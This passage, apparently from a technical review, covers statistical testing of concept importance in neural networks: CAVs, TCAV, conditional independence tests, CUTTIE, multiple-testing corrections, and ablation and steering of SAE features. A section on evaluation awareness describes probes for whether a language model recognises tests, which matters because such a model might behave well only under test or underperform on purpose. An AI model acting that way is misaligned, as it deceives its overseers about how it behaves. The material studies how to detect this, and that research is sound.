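A concept's CAV can also change meaning from one layer of a network to the next, even when the photographs stay the same. Nicolson and colleagues tested this by adding a CAV to one layer's activations, letting the network compute the next layer, and comparing the result with adding the next layer's own CAV for that concept. The two results matched better than they did with random CAVs, but they were not equivalent, even when the researchers adjusted the next layer's vector to make the match as close as possible.

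Nicolson and colleagues found that TCAV scores for the same concept sometimes disagreed between layers, which an analyst who tests a single layer would not notice. In ResNet-50, the scores for "striped" suggested that stripes favoured the classes "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but had no effect in earlier ones. Classifier accuracy did not reveal the disagreement, since it was above 96% in every layer they tested. They scored agreement from 0, when the layers are evenly split on the direction of the effect, to 1, when all layers agree. The average was 0.87 for a selection of concepts and classes in ResNet-50. In 14% of cases it was 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

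To study related concepts, researchers generated images of coloured, textured shapes and trained networks on different versions of the data. When colour and shape were independent, the concept activation vectors (CAVs) for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When all red shapes were triangles and all triangles were red, the two CAVs were nearly identical. The CAV for "red" also pointed away from those for "blue" and "green", so it partly meant "not blue" and "not green".

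In a version of the data where only triangles could be red, although triangles could also be other colours, "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues concluded that it probably did not use colour and that the score was misleading. The network's accuracy does not quite support that conclusion, because everything red in these data was a triangle, and a network could therefore treat redness as extra evidence and still make no mistakes. Testing it on red striped squares would settle the question.

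Where a concept appears in the example images matters because many layers of an image network preserve the rough layout of the picture, so a CAV can weight the left and right sides differently. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect striped triangles on the left of an image. CAVs from examples with stripes on the left got high scores, while CAVs from examples with stripes on the right often did no better than random ones. The difference was correct, since the class depended on position. But an analyst whose examples all had stripes on the right might conclude that the network ignored stripes.

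They found a less obvious case in their skin cancer classifier, where the CAV for dark borders around the photograph gave most weight to the top edge. Randomly flipping the examples made the CAVs for dark borders and similar features more accurate, and the results became significant in more layers. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest summing the activations across all positions before fitting the CAV. This made the probe for "building" much less likely to rely on the top corners of the image, where it may have been detecting sky. Summing would be a poor choice for dark borders, however, because they are defined partly by their position.

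### When a test only looks like a test

Researchers who study language models have the same difficulty with the concept "this is a test". A model that recognises tests might behave well only during them, so researchers fit probes to check whether its activations differ between test prompts and ordinary ones. But test prompts usually come from benchmarks with a rigid format, such as multiple-choice questions, while ordinary prompts come from chat logs.

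In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated the purpose of prompts from their format when studying Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She had another language model rewrite ordinary user requests as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as casual test prompts. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe labelled as tests.

| Prompts used to fit the probe | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, casual format | User requests, casual format | User requests, benchmark format |
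|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests and casual requests | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The usual kind of probe, in the first row, had learned to recognise the benchmark format. Prompt length does not explain the result, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the prompts used to fit the probe. Formal language does not explain it either, since rewriting requests in an academic tone without the benchmark format had almost no effect. The first estimate of the bias was too low because some rewritten requests accidentally included answers. Removing these raised the probe's error rate from 55–70% to about 94%.

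The second row is weaker evidence that a better-designed probe detects testing. The opening line of a dialogue may give no sign that it belongs to a test, so the probe may have learned to recognise that dataset instead. These prompts were also shorter than the user requests. The probe labelled all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use, which a general detector of tests should not do. Devbunova describes the casual test prompts as only an approximation.

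Later studies build such controls into their examples. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fits its probe to 16 pairs of prompts that share a task, style, length and topic but differ in whether the wording suggests a test. This removes the difference in format, but some of the test prompts explicitly mention a benchmark or test, so the probe might detect the mention and miss an unannounced test. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) warns that simple probes for truth often detect a topic such as geography instead. For another concept, it puts both groups of examples in the same question-and-answer format.

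*What are They Thinking?* (2026) used one language model and one prompt to write all the examples for a concept, so that differences in source could not reveal the label. It also checked each probe on 360 to 600 hand-labelled examples. Labelling that many examples is a lot of work for one concept. A probe fitted to a single model's writing also may not work on other text.

### Remedies and their limits

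Matched controls are the most direct way to separate a concept from other properties its examples share. As well as matching the number of photographs, an analyst can pair each striped shirt with a plain shirt in the same pose and lighting. But analysts can match only the properties they think of, and they can also match too much. Stripes create contrast, so choosing controls with equally high contrast removes part of what makes something look striped from the comparison. When good matches don't exist, the analyst can adjust for the other properties statistically.

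It also helps to have several people independently gather examples from different sources, such as fabric catalogues, wildlife photographs and street scenes. If stripes raise the zebra score with every set, a quirk of one source probably doesn't explain the result. But this comparison would miss a bias that all the sources share, and if the sets disagree, the analyst still has to work out why.

The analyst should also state the source of the random photographs and any exclusions. Ideally, the pool contains photographs that could have been in the concept set if they had shown stripes. As in the comparison of replicates, the analyst can test the choice of source by taking photographs without stripes from both the concept's source and the control's source, then fitting a CAV to separate the two groups. If this CAV also has a consistent effect on the zebra score, the choice of source can produce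 a result by itself.

Analysts should report every concept, example set and layer they tried. Otherwise, someone could test an irrelevant concept with five sets of photographs and report only the lowest p-value, which has a 23% chance of being below 0.05 if the tests are independent.

Dropping concepts because their CAVs are inaccurate can also distort the findings. In the skin cancer study, the CAVs for rulers, dark corners and dark borders were 80% to 90% accurate, while those for medical features reached at most 75%. An 80% cutoff would have kept only the photographic artefacts, and a reader who didn't know about the cutoff might conclude that no medical features mattered to the network. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class they explain, but this would also exclude relevant concepts, such as toilets, showers and bathtubs from an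 explanation of "bathroom". A complete report lets readers see such gaps, but it can't include properties the network uses that nobody has thought to name.

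## Whether the concept adds anything beyond correlated concepts

When an analyst can't find photographs that differ only in stripes, they can measure the other properties and test whether stripes provide any further information about the network's output. The conditional null hypothesis is that the output is independent of the concept given the other concepts on the analyst's list. The network always gives the same output for the same photograph, so "independent" here describes a pattern across many photographs.

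### Water, beaches and seagulls

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the concept "beach" matters when a network labels a photograph "seagull". The network actually responds to water, and answers "seagull" for 60% of photographs with water and 10% of those without, whether or not they show a beach. The table gives the results for 1,000 photographs.

| | Beach | No beach |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 216 of 360 (60%) | 84 of 140 (60%) |
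| No water | 4 of 40 (10%) | 46 of 460 (10%) |
| All photographs | 220 of 400 (55%) | 130 of 600 (22%) |

"Beach" passes a self-contained test, because the difference of 33 percentage points in the bottom row is nearly 11 standard errors from zero. It would also pass a competitive test if none of 39 other concepts, such as fences and lamps, made a difference of more than 10 points. It would then rank first out of 40, which gives a p-value of 0.025.

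"Beach" correctly fails the conditional test, because the presence of a beach doesn't change the share of "seagull" answers among photographs with water or among those without. "Water" passes, because it raises that share from 10% to 60% whether or not the photograph shows a beach. Venet and colleagues made the same kind of comparison when they adjusted cancer signatures for proliferation, and most of the signatures' associations with survival shrank.

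Many concept tests still don't condition on other concepts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tests whether each concept's importance differs from zero, so two concepts that usually occur together can both pass even if the model responds to only one. It also runs a t-test on scores from bootstrap samples of the images, which has the same flaw as repeated TCAV runs, because drawing more samples makes the result more significant without adding any new images.

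A conditional test depends on which other concepts the analyst includes and how well they are measured. If the analyst leaves out "water" or measures it badly, "beach" passes the test. Suppose 10% of the water labels are wrong, at random. Among photographs labelled as having water, the network classifies 59% of those with a beach and 47% of those without as "seagull". Among the rest, the figures are 35% and 12%. The beach label adds information to the faulty water label, so even a perfect test would reject the null hypothesis, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that beaches matter. Overlap between the directions for related concepts, which is common, is a further problem for measurements based on CAVs.

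### When two concepts hide each other

Suppose the analyst adds "sea" to the list, and it applies to exactly the same photographs as "water". Neither concept adds anything to the other, so both fail the conditional test. An analyst who reads each result separately would conclude that neither matters, although together they account for everything the network does in this example.

The problem is milder when two concepts are near-duplicates. The conditional null is then false for a concept that matters, but the evidence against it comes only from photographs where the two concepts disagree. In a linear regression, if the concepts have a correlation of 0.9, only 19% (1 − 0.9²) of the variation in one is not explained by the other, so the analyst needs about five times as many photographs to estimate its effect as precisely as if the two were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99, the analyst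 needs about 50 times as many.

The remedy is to test the pair together, with the null hypothesis that the output is independent of both "water" and "sea" given the other concepts on the list. This joint test can't show which of the two matters, but the data may not be enough to determine that anyway.

### Testing by betting

Teneggi and Sulam developed tests of the conditional null for concepts in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024). They study a fixed network in which an encoder turns a photograph into a vector, called an embedding, and a classifier turns the embedding into class scores. Each concept has a direction in the embedding space, which is either a CAV or the output of a model such as CLIP, which represents text and images in the same space. The amount of a concept in a photograph is the inner product of the photograph's embedding and the concept's direction. Teneggi and Sulam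 define three kinds of importance.

| Importance | Null hypothesis | If it holds for "beach" |
|---|---|---|
| Global | The class score is independent of the concept | The amount of beach doesn't help to predict the "seagull" score |
| Global conditional | The class score is independent of the concept given all the others | The amount of beach doesn't help someone who already knows the amounts of water, sky and so on |
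| Local conditional | For one photograph, fixing the concept at its observed amount, on top of some of the others, doesn't change the distribution of scores | Among photographs with as much water as this one, those that also have as much beach get the same range of scores |

Testing any of these hypotheses is different from testing whether the sensitivity is zero. Teneggi and Sulam prove that even when the classifier is linear, a concept whose direction is at right angles to the classifier's weights can be associated with the score. For example, if every embedding has length 1, a large amount of one concept limits the amounts of the others, so the amounts are related even when the concepts' directions are at right angles. They also prove that a step along a concept's direction can change the score even when the amount of the concept is independent of the score.

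#### How the wealth grows

The analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis in a series of rounds, using new photographs each time. After round t, the wealth is

K(t) = K(t − 1) × (1 + v × κ)

where v is the fraction of the wealth that the analyst bets, chosen before seeing the result, and κ is the payoff, between −1 and 1. If the null hypothesis is true, the payoff must average zero, which makes the game fair. The analyst rejects the hypothesis once the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a significance level of 0.05.

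For the global conditional test, the analyst replaces the photograph's amount of beach with a substitute, drawn at random from the amounts in photographs with the same amounts of everything else. If the null hypothesis is true, the real value and the substitute are interchangeable, so the "seagull" score can't be used to tell them apart. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares several payoffs for such tests. One of the simplest is 1 if a prediction model makes a smaller error with the real value than with the substitute, and −1 if it makes a larger one. Teneggi and Sulam instead use a smooth payoff, computed by a function trained on earlier photographs to distinguish real values from substitutes.

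Suppose the analyst uses the simple payoff and always bets half the wealth. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. Eight wins in a row turn a starting wealth of 1 into 25.6, which is enough to reject. With one loss, rejecting takes ten wins.

The threshold of 20 works because nobody can expect to profit from a fair game. If the analyst had more than a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, they could stop there and their expected wealth would be more than 1. The false positive rate is therefore at most 5%, however often the analyst checks.

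Ordinary p-values don't allow an analyst to keep checking the result and stop once it is significant. Computing one after each fifth of the data, and stopping as soon as it falls below 0.05, gives a false positive rate of about 14%. A test that does allow early stopping also saves computing time. Teneggi and Sulam point out that the usual version of the conditional test draws substitutes for the whole dataset 100 times or more, while theirs goes through the data once at most.

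Teneggi and Sulam also rank concepts by stopping time, treating those that need fewer photographs as more important. A p-value is poorly suited to ranking because it doesn't measure effect size. But a conditional test will also take longer to reject the null hypothesis for a concept with a near-duplicate on the list, so a low rank may reflect redundancy rather than a weak effect. Teneggi and Sulam say that guarantees about these stopping times remain an open question.

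#### Drawing the substitutes

The conditional test needs an accurate model of how the concepts occur together, but not a model of how the network works. To draw a substitute amount of beach for a photograph, Teneggi and Sulam weight every photograph in a training set by how closely its other concepts match those of the original. They then pick one at random according to these weights and add a little noise to its amount of beach.

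The matching can't be too strict, or only a handful of photographs would have any weight. For their experiments with estimated distributions, Teneggi and Sulam set the weights so that each substitute was effectively drawn from about 2,000 photographs. One of their training sets, Imagenette, has only 9,469, so this was about a fifth of the collection. They acknowledge that effectively drawing from more photographs weakens the conditioning.

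The test can produce false positives if the sampler doesn't condition closely enough on the correlated concepts. In the seagull example, 72% of photographs with water show a beach. If the sampler ignored water completely, only 40% of the substitutes would be beaches. The bettor could then often tell the real value from the substitute by looking at the water label, and would win even if the network's output had nothing to do with either concept. A sampler that accounts for water only roughly causes a smaller bias in the same direction.

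#### What the experiments found

In one experiment, Teneggi and Sulam trained a network to count coloured digits in images. They generated the images so that blue zeros affected the number of green fives, and green fives and orange threes together affected the number of red threes. Blue zeros were therefore related to red threes only through green fives. The network's counts were more than 99% accurate.

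Each test was run 100 times on the network's count of red threes. The conditional test kept its false positive rate for blue zeros within the 5% limit. The global test did the same for blue twos and purple sevens, which had no connection to red threes. With only 100 images, however, the conditional test ranked the irrelevant blue twos above green fives. A version of the test limited to linear comparisons of distributions almost never rejected the null hypothesis.

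In this experiment, Teneggi and Sulam knew how they had generated the digits, so they could draw substitutes from the exact distribution. The result supports the betting procedure but not the approximate sampler they used on photographs. Nobody knows which null hypotheses are true for the photographs, so those experiments can't provide a false positive rate.

In the digit experiment, the local test found green fives important to the count of red threes whenever the image contained an orange three. Pixel heat maps highlighted only the red threes, which Teneggi and Sulam argue could mislead users. But the heat maps may correctly show which digits the network uses. If someone erased a green five and left the red threes alone, an accurate counter should give the same number of red threes. "Importance" here reflects a relationship between green fives and red threes in the images, which the network's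 accurate counts reproduced.

Teneggi and Sulam used animal photographs to test 20 attributes for each of ten species, half of them common in the species and half absent. They checked whether each method's top ten attributes were the ones present, and averaged the results over eight vision-language models. The F1 score was 0.65 for the global test, 0.57 for the conditional test and 0.53 for an older method that fits a linear model to the concepts. Picking ten attributes at random would give 0.5, so the conditional test did only slightly better than chance. This isn't necessarily a failure, because a present attribute can add nothing to the others and an absent one can matter, as spots might in ruling out a zebra.

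The local test did much better on photographs of birds, with an F1 score of 0.93 when it conditioned on one other concept and 0.88 when it conditioned on four. This task was easier because the researchers used human labels and chose attributes typical of each species. They expected the lower score with four concepts, since each concept has less to add when the test already accounts for more of the others. A report of a conditional test should therefore always list the concepts it conditioned on.

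### Why no test works for all data

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no test can avoid the difficulty of modelling the other concepts. Suppose the conditioning variable is continuous, like an amount of water, and a test's false positive rate is at most 5% for every distribution of the data in which the null hypothesis is true. Then its power is also at most 5% against any alternative, at any sample size, so it is no better than rejecting the null hypothesis at random 5% of the time.

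He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, give an example of why conditional independence is hard to test. The thirtieth decimal digit of a random number C influences two measurements, A and B. The measurements look strongly related, and C looks irrelevant to both. Yet A and B are independent given C, because C contains the digit that connects them. No one would find this without knowing which digit to check. Shah and Peters show that for any data in which the concept does add something, there is another distribution that the test cannot distinguish from it, but in which a hidden connection of this kind accounts for the apparent effect. A test that rejects independence in the first case will therefore also wrongly reject it in the second.

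Such hidden digits are unlikely in photographs, and conditional tests can still be useful. But the theorem means that each test has to rule out some possibilities by assumption, and an analyst should know which ones.

One option is to condition only on variables that take a few values. With a yes-or-no label for water, the analyst can run an ordinary test among the photographs with water and another among those without, then combine the results. This becomes impractical as concepts are added, because 19 other yes-or-no concepts have 524,288 combinations, and most would contain no photographs. A second option is to know the distribution of the concept given the others, as Teneggi and Sulam assume. A third is to assume that a regression can predict the concept and the output well enough from the other concepts.

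### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters based their own test on regression. The analyst predicts the concept from the other concepts, then predicts the output from the same concepts. For each photograph, they multiply the two prediction errors to get R. The test statistic, called the generalised covariance measure (GCM), is

T = √n × (average of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where n is the number of photographs. If the concept adds nothing, an unexpectedly high amount of it should not go with an unexpectedly high output, so R averages zero and T roughly follows a standard normal distribution.

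In the seagull example, 72% of photographs with water show a beach and 60% get the answer "seagull". For a photograph with water, a beach and the answer "seagull", the errors are 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and their product R is 0.112. Across all 1,000 photographs, R averages exactly zero. If the regressions ignored water, they would predict 0.4 for beach and 0.35 for "seagull" for every photograph. R would then average 0.08, and T would be about 11.

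The main condition on the regressions is that the product of their mean squared errors, measured against the best possible predictions, shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of photographs. With 10,000 photographs, it's enough for each error to be far below 0.01. Many regression methods can achieve this, and analysts have more experience judging a regression than a joint distribution.

Inaccurate regressions produce more false positives. In simulations by He et al., a closely related test with a significance threshold of 0.05 had a false positive rate of 21% when the regressions and the search for leftover dependence used the same parts of the conditioning variable, and 10% when they used different parts. Collecting more test data raises the rate further unless the regressions also improve, because the test becomes precise enough to detect their errors. Fitting the regressions on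 separate data doesn't solve the problem.

The GCM can also miss a real effect, because it averages over all photographs. If beaches raised the "seagull" score in calm water and lowered it by the same amount in rough water, the products would cancel and T would stay close to zero.

### Testing clusters of units with CUTTIE

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) uses the GCM to handle near-duplicates. Its method, CUTTIE, starts from a layer's units instead of a list of named concepts. It searches for groups of units that carry information the rest of the layer lacks, and researchers then work out which concepts those units represent.

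CUTTIE needs three separate samples. Researchers train the network on the first and then leave it unchanged. They use the second to measure the correlation between each pair of units and arrange the units in a tree, with the whole layer at the top, single units at the bottom, and strongly correlated units on the same branch. They use the third for the tests.

Testing starts with the whole layer and moves down to a cluster's two branches only if the cluster is significant. At each step, the null hypothesis is that the cluster carries no information about the outcome beyond what the units outside it carry. The researchers compute the GCM for every unit in the cluster and every class, then compare the largest value with the largest values from simulated data that have the same correlations but no effect.

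Each p-value is multiplied by the number of units in the layer divided by the number in the cluster. For a layer of 32 units and a significance threshold of 0.05, the p-value cutoff before this adjustment is 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.0125 for a cluster of eight and 0.0016 for a single unit.

This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. The largest clusters for which the null hypothesis is true don't overlap, and the procedure can't make a false rejection inside one without first rejecting the whole cluster. If these clusters contain 16, eight and four of the 32 units, their chances of a false rejection are at most 0.025, 0.0125 and 0.00625, which add up to less than 0.05. The sum can't exceed 0.05 for any other combination, because the clusters can't contain more than 32 units in total.

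#### Activations and relevance scores

The outcome in CUTTIE's null hypothesis is the real quantity that the network is meant to predict, not the network's prediction. The meaning of a significant result depends on how the researchers score the units.

When the test uses activations, a significant result means that the tested units contain information about the outcome that the rest of the layer doesn't, whether or not the network uses it. Relevance scores instead trace the network's output for a class back through the layers, giving each unit a share according to its contribution. With these scores, a significant result means that the network uses the units differently for different classes, and that these differences carry information about the real outcome.

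In a simulation comparing activations with relevance scores, the researchers built a network with 32 units, each of which detected one short DNA pattern. Sixteen of the patterns affected the outcome, but the network used only eight of those, along with eight that had no effect, which the researchers call shortcuts. They ran the procedure 200 times for each of several sample sizes. With activations, CUTTIE found all 16 informative units, given enough data. With relevance scores, it found only the eight informative units that the network used. The family-wise error rate stayed close to 5%, whereas picking the units with the highest scores almost always included a wrong one.

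The eight shortcuts affected the network's output as much as the eight informative units it used, but CUTTIE is designed to ignore them because they carry no information about the real outcome. An auditor looking for such shortcuts therefore needs a test that uses the network's own output as the outcome, as in Teneggi and Sulam's approach.

#### Correlated patterns in the simulation

In another version, some shortcuts had a correlation of 0.5 with informative patterns. A test of each unit on its own, without conditioning, then had a family-wise error rate close to 100% in large samples, while CUTTIE's stayed near 5%.

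With relevance scores, CUTTIE selected four of the shortcuts in large samples. These selections weren't statistical errors, because the shortcuts carried information that was no longer available elsewhere. They were correlated with informative units that the network didn't use, and the researchers had removed those units because their relevance was always zero. Similarly, "beach" carries extra information when "water" is missing from the list.

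The researchers also created four pairs of units with a correlation of 0.9. Conditional tests of single units needed at least 2,000 observations to detect them reliably with activations, and 4,000 with relevance scores. CUTTIE almost always found either the pair or one of its members, even with 200 observations. But it was no better than the simpler tests at identifying individual units, because it applied the same strict threshold to them.

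#### Cell types in zebrafish embryos

The researchers then applied CUTTIE to a network that reads a stretch of 512 DNA letters and predicts how accessible it is in 12 types of zebrafish cell. Accessible DNA is often involved in switching genes on. They used relevance scores and 18,000 stretches from two chromosomes kept out of training. CUTTIE selected 112 of the 352 units in five layers, with a family-wise error rate of at most 2.5%.

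Next, they identified the DNA letters that drove each selected unit and compared the patterns with a database of known binding sites for proteins that regulate genes. Several patterns matched binding sites for proteins with known roles in the relevant kind of cell, such as GATA2 in the endoderm, the layer that forms the gut. The network was given no information about these binding sites, so the matches are encouraging. Comparing them with matches for the 240 units that CUTTIE didn't select would make the evidence stronger.

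The 2.5% applies to the selection of units, not to the biological labels, and it may be slightly optimistic. The guarantee requires the test data to be independent of the training, but the researchers used the same two chromosomes to choose the best version of the network. It also requires the DNA stretches to be independent of one another, but neighbouring ones may behave alike.

### Ten thousand tests at once

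An analyst who tests 50 concepts in 10 layers for 20 classes runs 50 × 10 × 20 = 10,000 tests. If no concept matters anywhere, a significance threshold of 0.05 will produce 500 false positives on average.

Correlation between the tests doesn't change the average number of false positives, but it tends to make them come in groups. The analyst uses the same photographs for every layer, and the layers contain similar information. A concept that looks important by chance in one layer will therefore often look important in the next, so agreement between layers is weaker evidence than it seems.

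A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. A test that ranks a concept among random batches would need at least 199,999 batches to reach a p-value that low. The correction affects betting tests less because each win multiplies the wealth. The wealth threshold rises from 20 to 200,000, but reaching it in the earlier example takes 31 wins in a row instead of eight.

When a few mistakes are acceptable, the analyst can control the false discovery rate instead. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 null hypotheses are false, and the tests have 80% power. Without a correction, the analyst would report about 800 real effects and 450 false ones, so 36% of the findings would be wrong. Teneggi and Sulam keep the expected share of false findings at or below 5% by reducing the wealth required after each discovery. With 20 concepts, the first discovery requires a wealth of 400, the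 second 200 and the third 133. The 5% limit holds however the tests are correlated, which is useful when the concepts overlap.

If someone tests 10 layers at 0.05 each, the chance of at least one false positive can be as high as 50%, even if the procedure within each layer is correct. An analyst can reduce the number of tests by choosing one layer and a few classes in advance, or divide the allowed error rate among the layers. The zebrafish researchers tested each of their five layers at 0.005, for an overall error rate of at most 2.5%.

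None of these corrections accounts for correlations between concepts. In the seagull example, the unconditional p-value for "beach" is so small that it would remain significant after correcting for far more than 10,000 tests. The association between beaches and "seagull" answers is real, and only conditioning on water shows that beaches add nothing beyond it.

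## Whether intervening on the concept changes the output

Conditional tests use unaltered photographs. In the seagull example, they can show that beaches add no information about the network's output once the analyst knows about water, but they can't show how the output would change if the activations represented water less strongly. To find that out, the analyst has to change the activations and rerun the rest of the network. Ablation removes a concept's direction from the activations, and steering adds it.

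### Information that goes unused

Later layers may not use all the information that an earlier layer contains. Suppose a layer has one unit for body shape and one for stripes, and the zebra score is twice the first unit's value. A probe can detect stripes perfectly from the second unit, but removing the stripe information from the layer doesn't change the score. Stripes will still correlate with the score if most of the striped animals in the photographs are also horse-shaped. A network can also use a concept so weakly that other evidence outweighs it.

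Language models that write code may provide a real example. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) estimated a direction for code security from pairs of secure and insecure programs. In a password function with an insecure hashing method, the activations at several tokens pointed clearly towards the insecure side, yet models often write code like this. The researchers suggest that the models may give more weight to coherent text than to security. They illustrate this with one pair of functions, which doesn't show how often it happens.

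*Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* reports that a direction for the concept "this is a test" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct detected test-like framing with an AUC of about 0.81. Detection alone doesn't show whether the direction causes the model to underperform on purpose, so the study examines this separately.

### The steps of ablation and steering

To ablate a concept, the analyst runs an input through the network up to the chosen layer and subtracts the part of the activations that lies along the concept's direction. If a is the vector of activations and v is a direction of length 1, the new activations are

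a′ = a − (a · v)v

The analyst then runs the remaining layers on a′ and compares the output with the original output. In the earlier two-unit example, the CAV for stripes was (0.6, 0.8) and one striped photograph had activations (4, 5). Their dot product is 6.4, so ablation subtracts 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.16, −0.12).

Removing the whole component can produce activations unlike any the network normally computes. A milder version replaces the component with its average over other inputs. The three random photographs in that example average 0.6 along the CAV, so the analyst would subtract only 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8), leaving (0.52, 0.36).

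For an SAE feature, the analyst can subtract the feature's activation times its direction. This removes only that feature's contribution and keeps what other features contribute along the same direction.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead:

a′ = a + αv

α sets the strength of the intervention. In a language model, the analyst usually intervenes at every token while the model generates text, then measures how the text changes.

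Adding a concept and removing it (ablation) can give different results. When the zebra score has levelled off, as in the earlier example, only removing stripes changes it. In a picture of a horse, adding stripes may raise the zebra score, but ablation does nothing because there are no stripes to remove.

### When an effect is specific

Any large enough change to a layer will affect the output. To show that an effect is specific to stripes, an analyst needs to check that it is larger on striped photographs than on others, and that this difference is larger than the one a matched control produces. The table gives invented figures for the average fall in the zebra score.

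| Direction removed | Striped photographs | Other photographs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Matched control | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Only 0.9 of the 2.5 difference is evidence about stripes in particular, because the control also has a difference of 1.6. The control's difference may exist because striped photographs start with high zebra scores and have further to fall.

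An intervention's specificity also depends on how it affects other outputs. A steering vector that makes a model more truthful may also make it more or less likely to flatter the user. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that measures how steering against bias, harmful output or hallucination changes other behaviours, such as sycophancy.

### Ablating features with a strong association

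*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, the October 2026 study of SAE features, made both comparisons. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers of Pythia-160M and two of Pythia-410M. They used 60% of their text to train the SAEs, 20% to give each feature a concept and 20% to test the effects of ablation. A feature's concept was the next token it most favoured, according to

enrichment = P(next token is C, given that the feature is active) / P(next token is C)

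They selected the 150 most enriched features in each layer, all of which were above the threshold of 4.

The 16 null features that failed this threshold were easy to reject, and the researchers acknowledge that they provide only a weak test. Each layer had four: a random direction, a real feature's direction with its coordinates shuffled, the same feature's direction with heavy noise added, and a feature that was almost never active. None had an enrichment above 1.2, while the real features used to make the shuffled and noisy versions had enrichments of 137 to 187.

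For the ablation test, they measured the loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. The specificity score is

S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / SE

where ΔL_C is the average rise in loss at positions where the next token is the concept, ΔL_other is the rise elsewhere, and SE is the standard error of the difference. Ablation supports a feature if S is above 1.96 and ΔL_C is positive. For example, if the loss rises by 0.30 on the concept and 0.05 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.10, then S is 2.5 and the feature passes. The researchers calculated the standard error from whole sequences of text, which avoids treating neighbouring tokens as independent.

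The researchers matched each selected feature with three control features from the same layer that were active about as often and as strongly but had different concepts. They then ablated the controls and measured the damage to the selected feature's concept.

| Model and layer | Features tested | Supported by ablation | Matched controls supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 24% | 0% |
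| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 54% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 42% | 2% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 58% | 0% |
| All | 405 | 45% | 0.5% |

The control rate is low partly because it is based on the majority result of three controls. With only the first control for each feature, the rate is 2%, close to the 2.5% expected by chance at this threshold. The gap between 45% and 2% is still strong evidence that enriched features tend to have specific effects.

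A higher enrichment threshold would not have helped much, since ablation supported only 55% of the ten most enriched features in each layer. The 45% figure is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, which accounts for features sharing a concept, is 29% to 58%.

An earlier run, with one control per feature, gave 46% against 7%. After seeing that result, the researchers changed how they defined concepts, how they removed features and how they calculated standard errors. The final result was similar, which suggests that the main finding doesn't depend on these details, although they had not fully fixed the final analysis in advance.

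#### Features that nobody could test

The researchers selected 600 features but tested only 405. Four had no suitable control, and 191 had concepts that were too rare in the text reserved for ablation. Among those 191 features, 118 shared one concept, the token "send" in "Townsend". The token appeared 140 times in one article in the text used to assign concepts, but never in the text reserved for ablation.

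Leaving out the 191 untestable features is more reasonable than counting them as failures, provided that the report gives their number, because missing evidence isn't evidence of no effect. Counting them all as failures would lower the overall rate from 45% to 31%. The exclusions don't seem to have favoured strongly enriched features, because the median enrichment was 53 for the untestable features and 55 for the others.

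#### Checking that the test can detect an effect

A test that supports 45% of features could be correct about the other 55%, or it could be missing real effects. A positive control helps distinguish these possibilities by applying the test to something that should pass. The researchers used the gradient of the concept token's logit, the direction in which a small step raises that token's score fastest. Removing that direction should damage predictions of the token more than other predictions.

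In Pythia-160M, the test detected 79% of these directions in layer 4 and all of them in layer 8, or 90% overall. It supported 40% of the enriched features in the same two layers. If the test detected 90% of the features with real specific effects and had no false positives, about 44% of the enriched features would have such effects. But a direction chosen for its influence on a token may be easier to detect than an ordinary feature, so the true share could be higher.

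The positive controls did not work in Pythia-410M. In layer 8, removing the gradient direction damaged the concept less than it damaged other predictions in 93% of cases. One possible reason is that the gradient measures how sensitive the token's score is to changes in the activations, not what the activations contain. If the activations have a negative component along the gradient, removing it raises the score. The test detected only 7% of the positive controls in that layer but 42% of the enriched features, so the controls are a poor measure of the test's sensitivity there.

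### When other pathways compensate

Ablation can also fail because the network has another way to produce the same output. In the two-component network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, removing either component alone doesn't change the output when both are active, so an analyst who tests them separately would conclude that neither matters. Geneticists have the same problem when they delete a gene whose duplicate can perform the same function.

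The backup's contribution may also increase after the ablation. Suppose feature A contributes 3 points to the zebra score and a later feature, B, contributes 1. When the analyst removes A, B's contribution rises to 3, so the score falls only from 4 to 3. To measure A's contribution, the analyst can record B's activation in the intact network and hold it at that value while removing A. The score then falls by 3.

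The small fall shows that the output depends little on A alone. It doesn't show that the output depends little on stripes, because B may carry information about stripes too. To test the concept, the analyst has to remove every feature that carries it and compare the effect with that of removing other groups of features that are equally large and active. Finding the right group is difficult, because testing every pair among 150 features would already take 11,175 tests, and the group might contain more than two.

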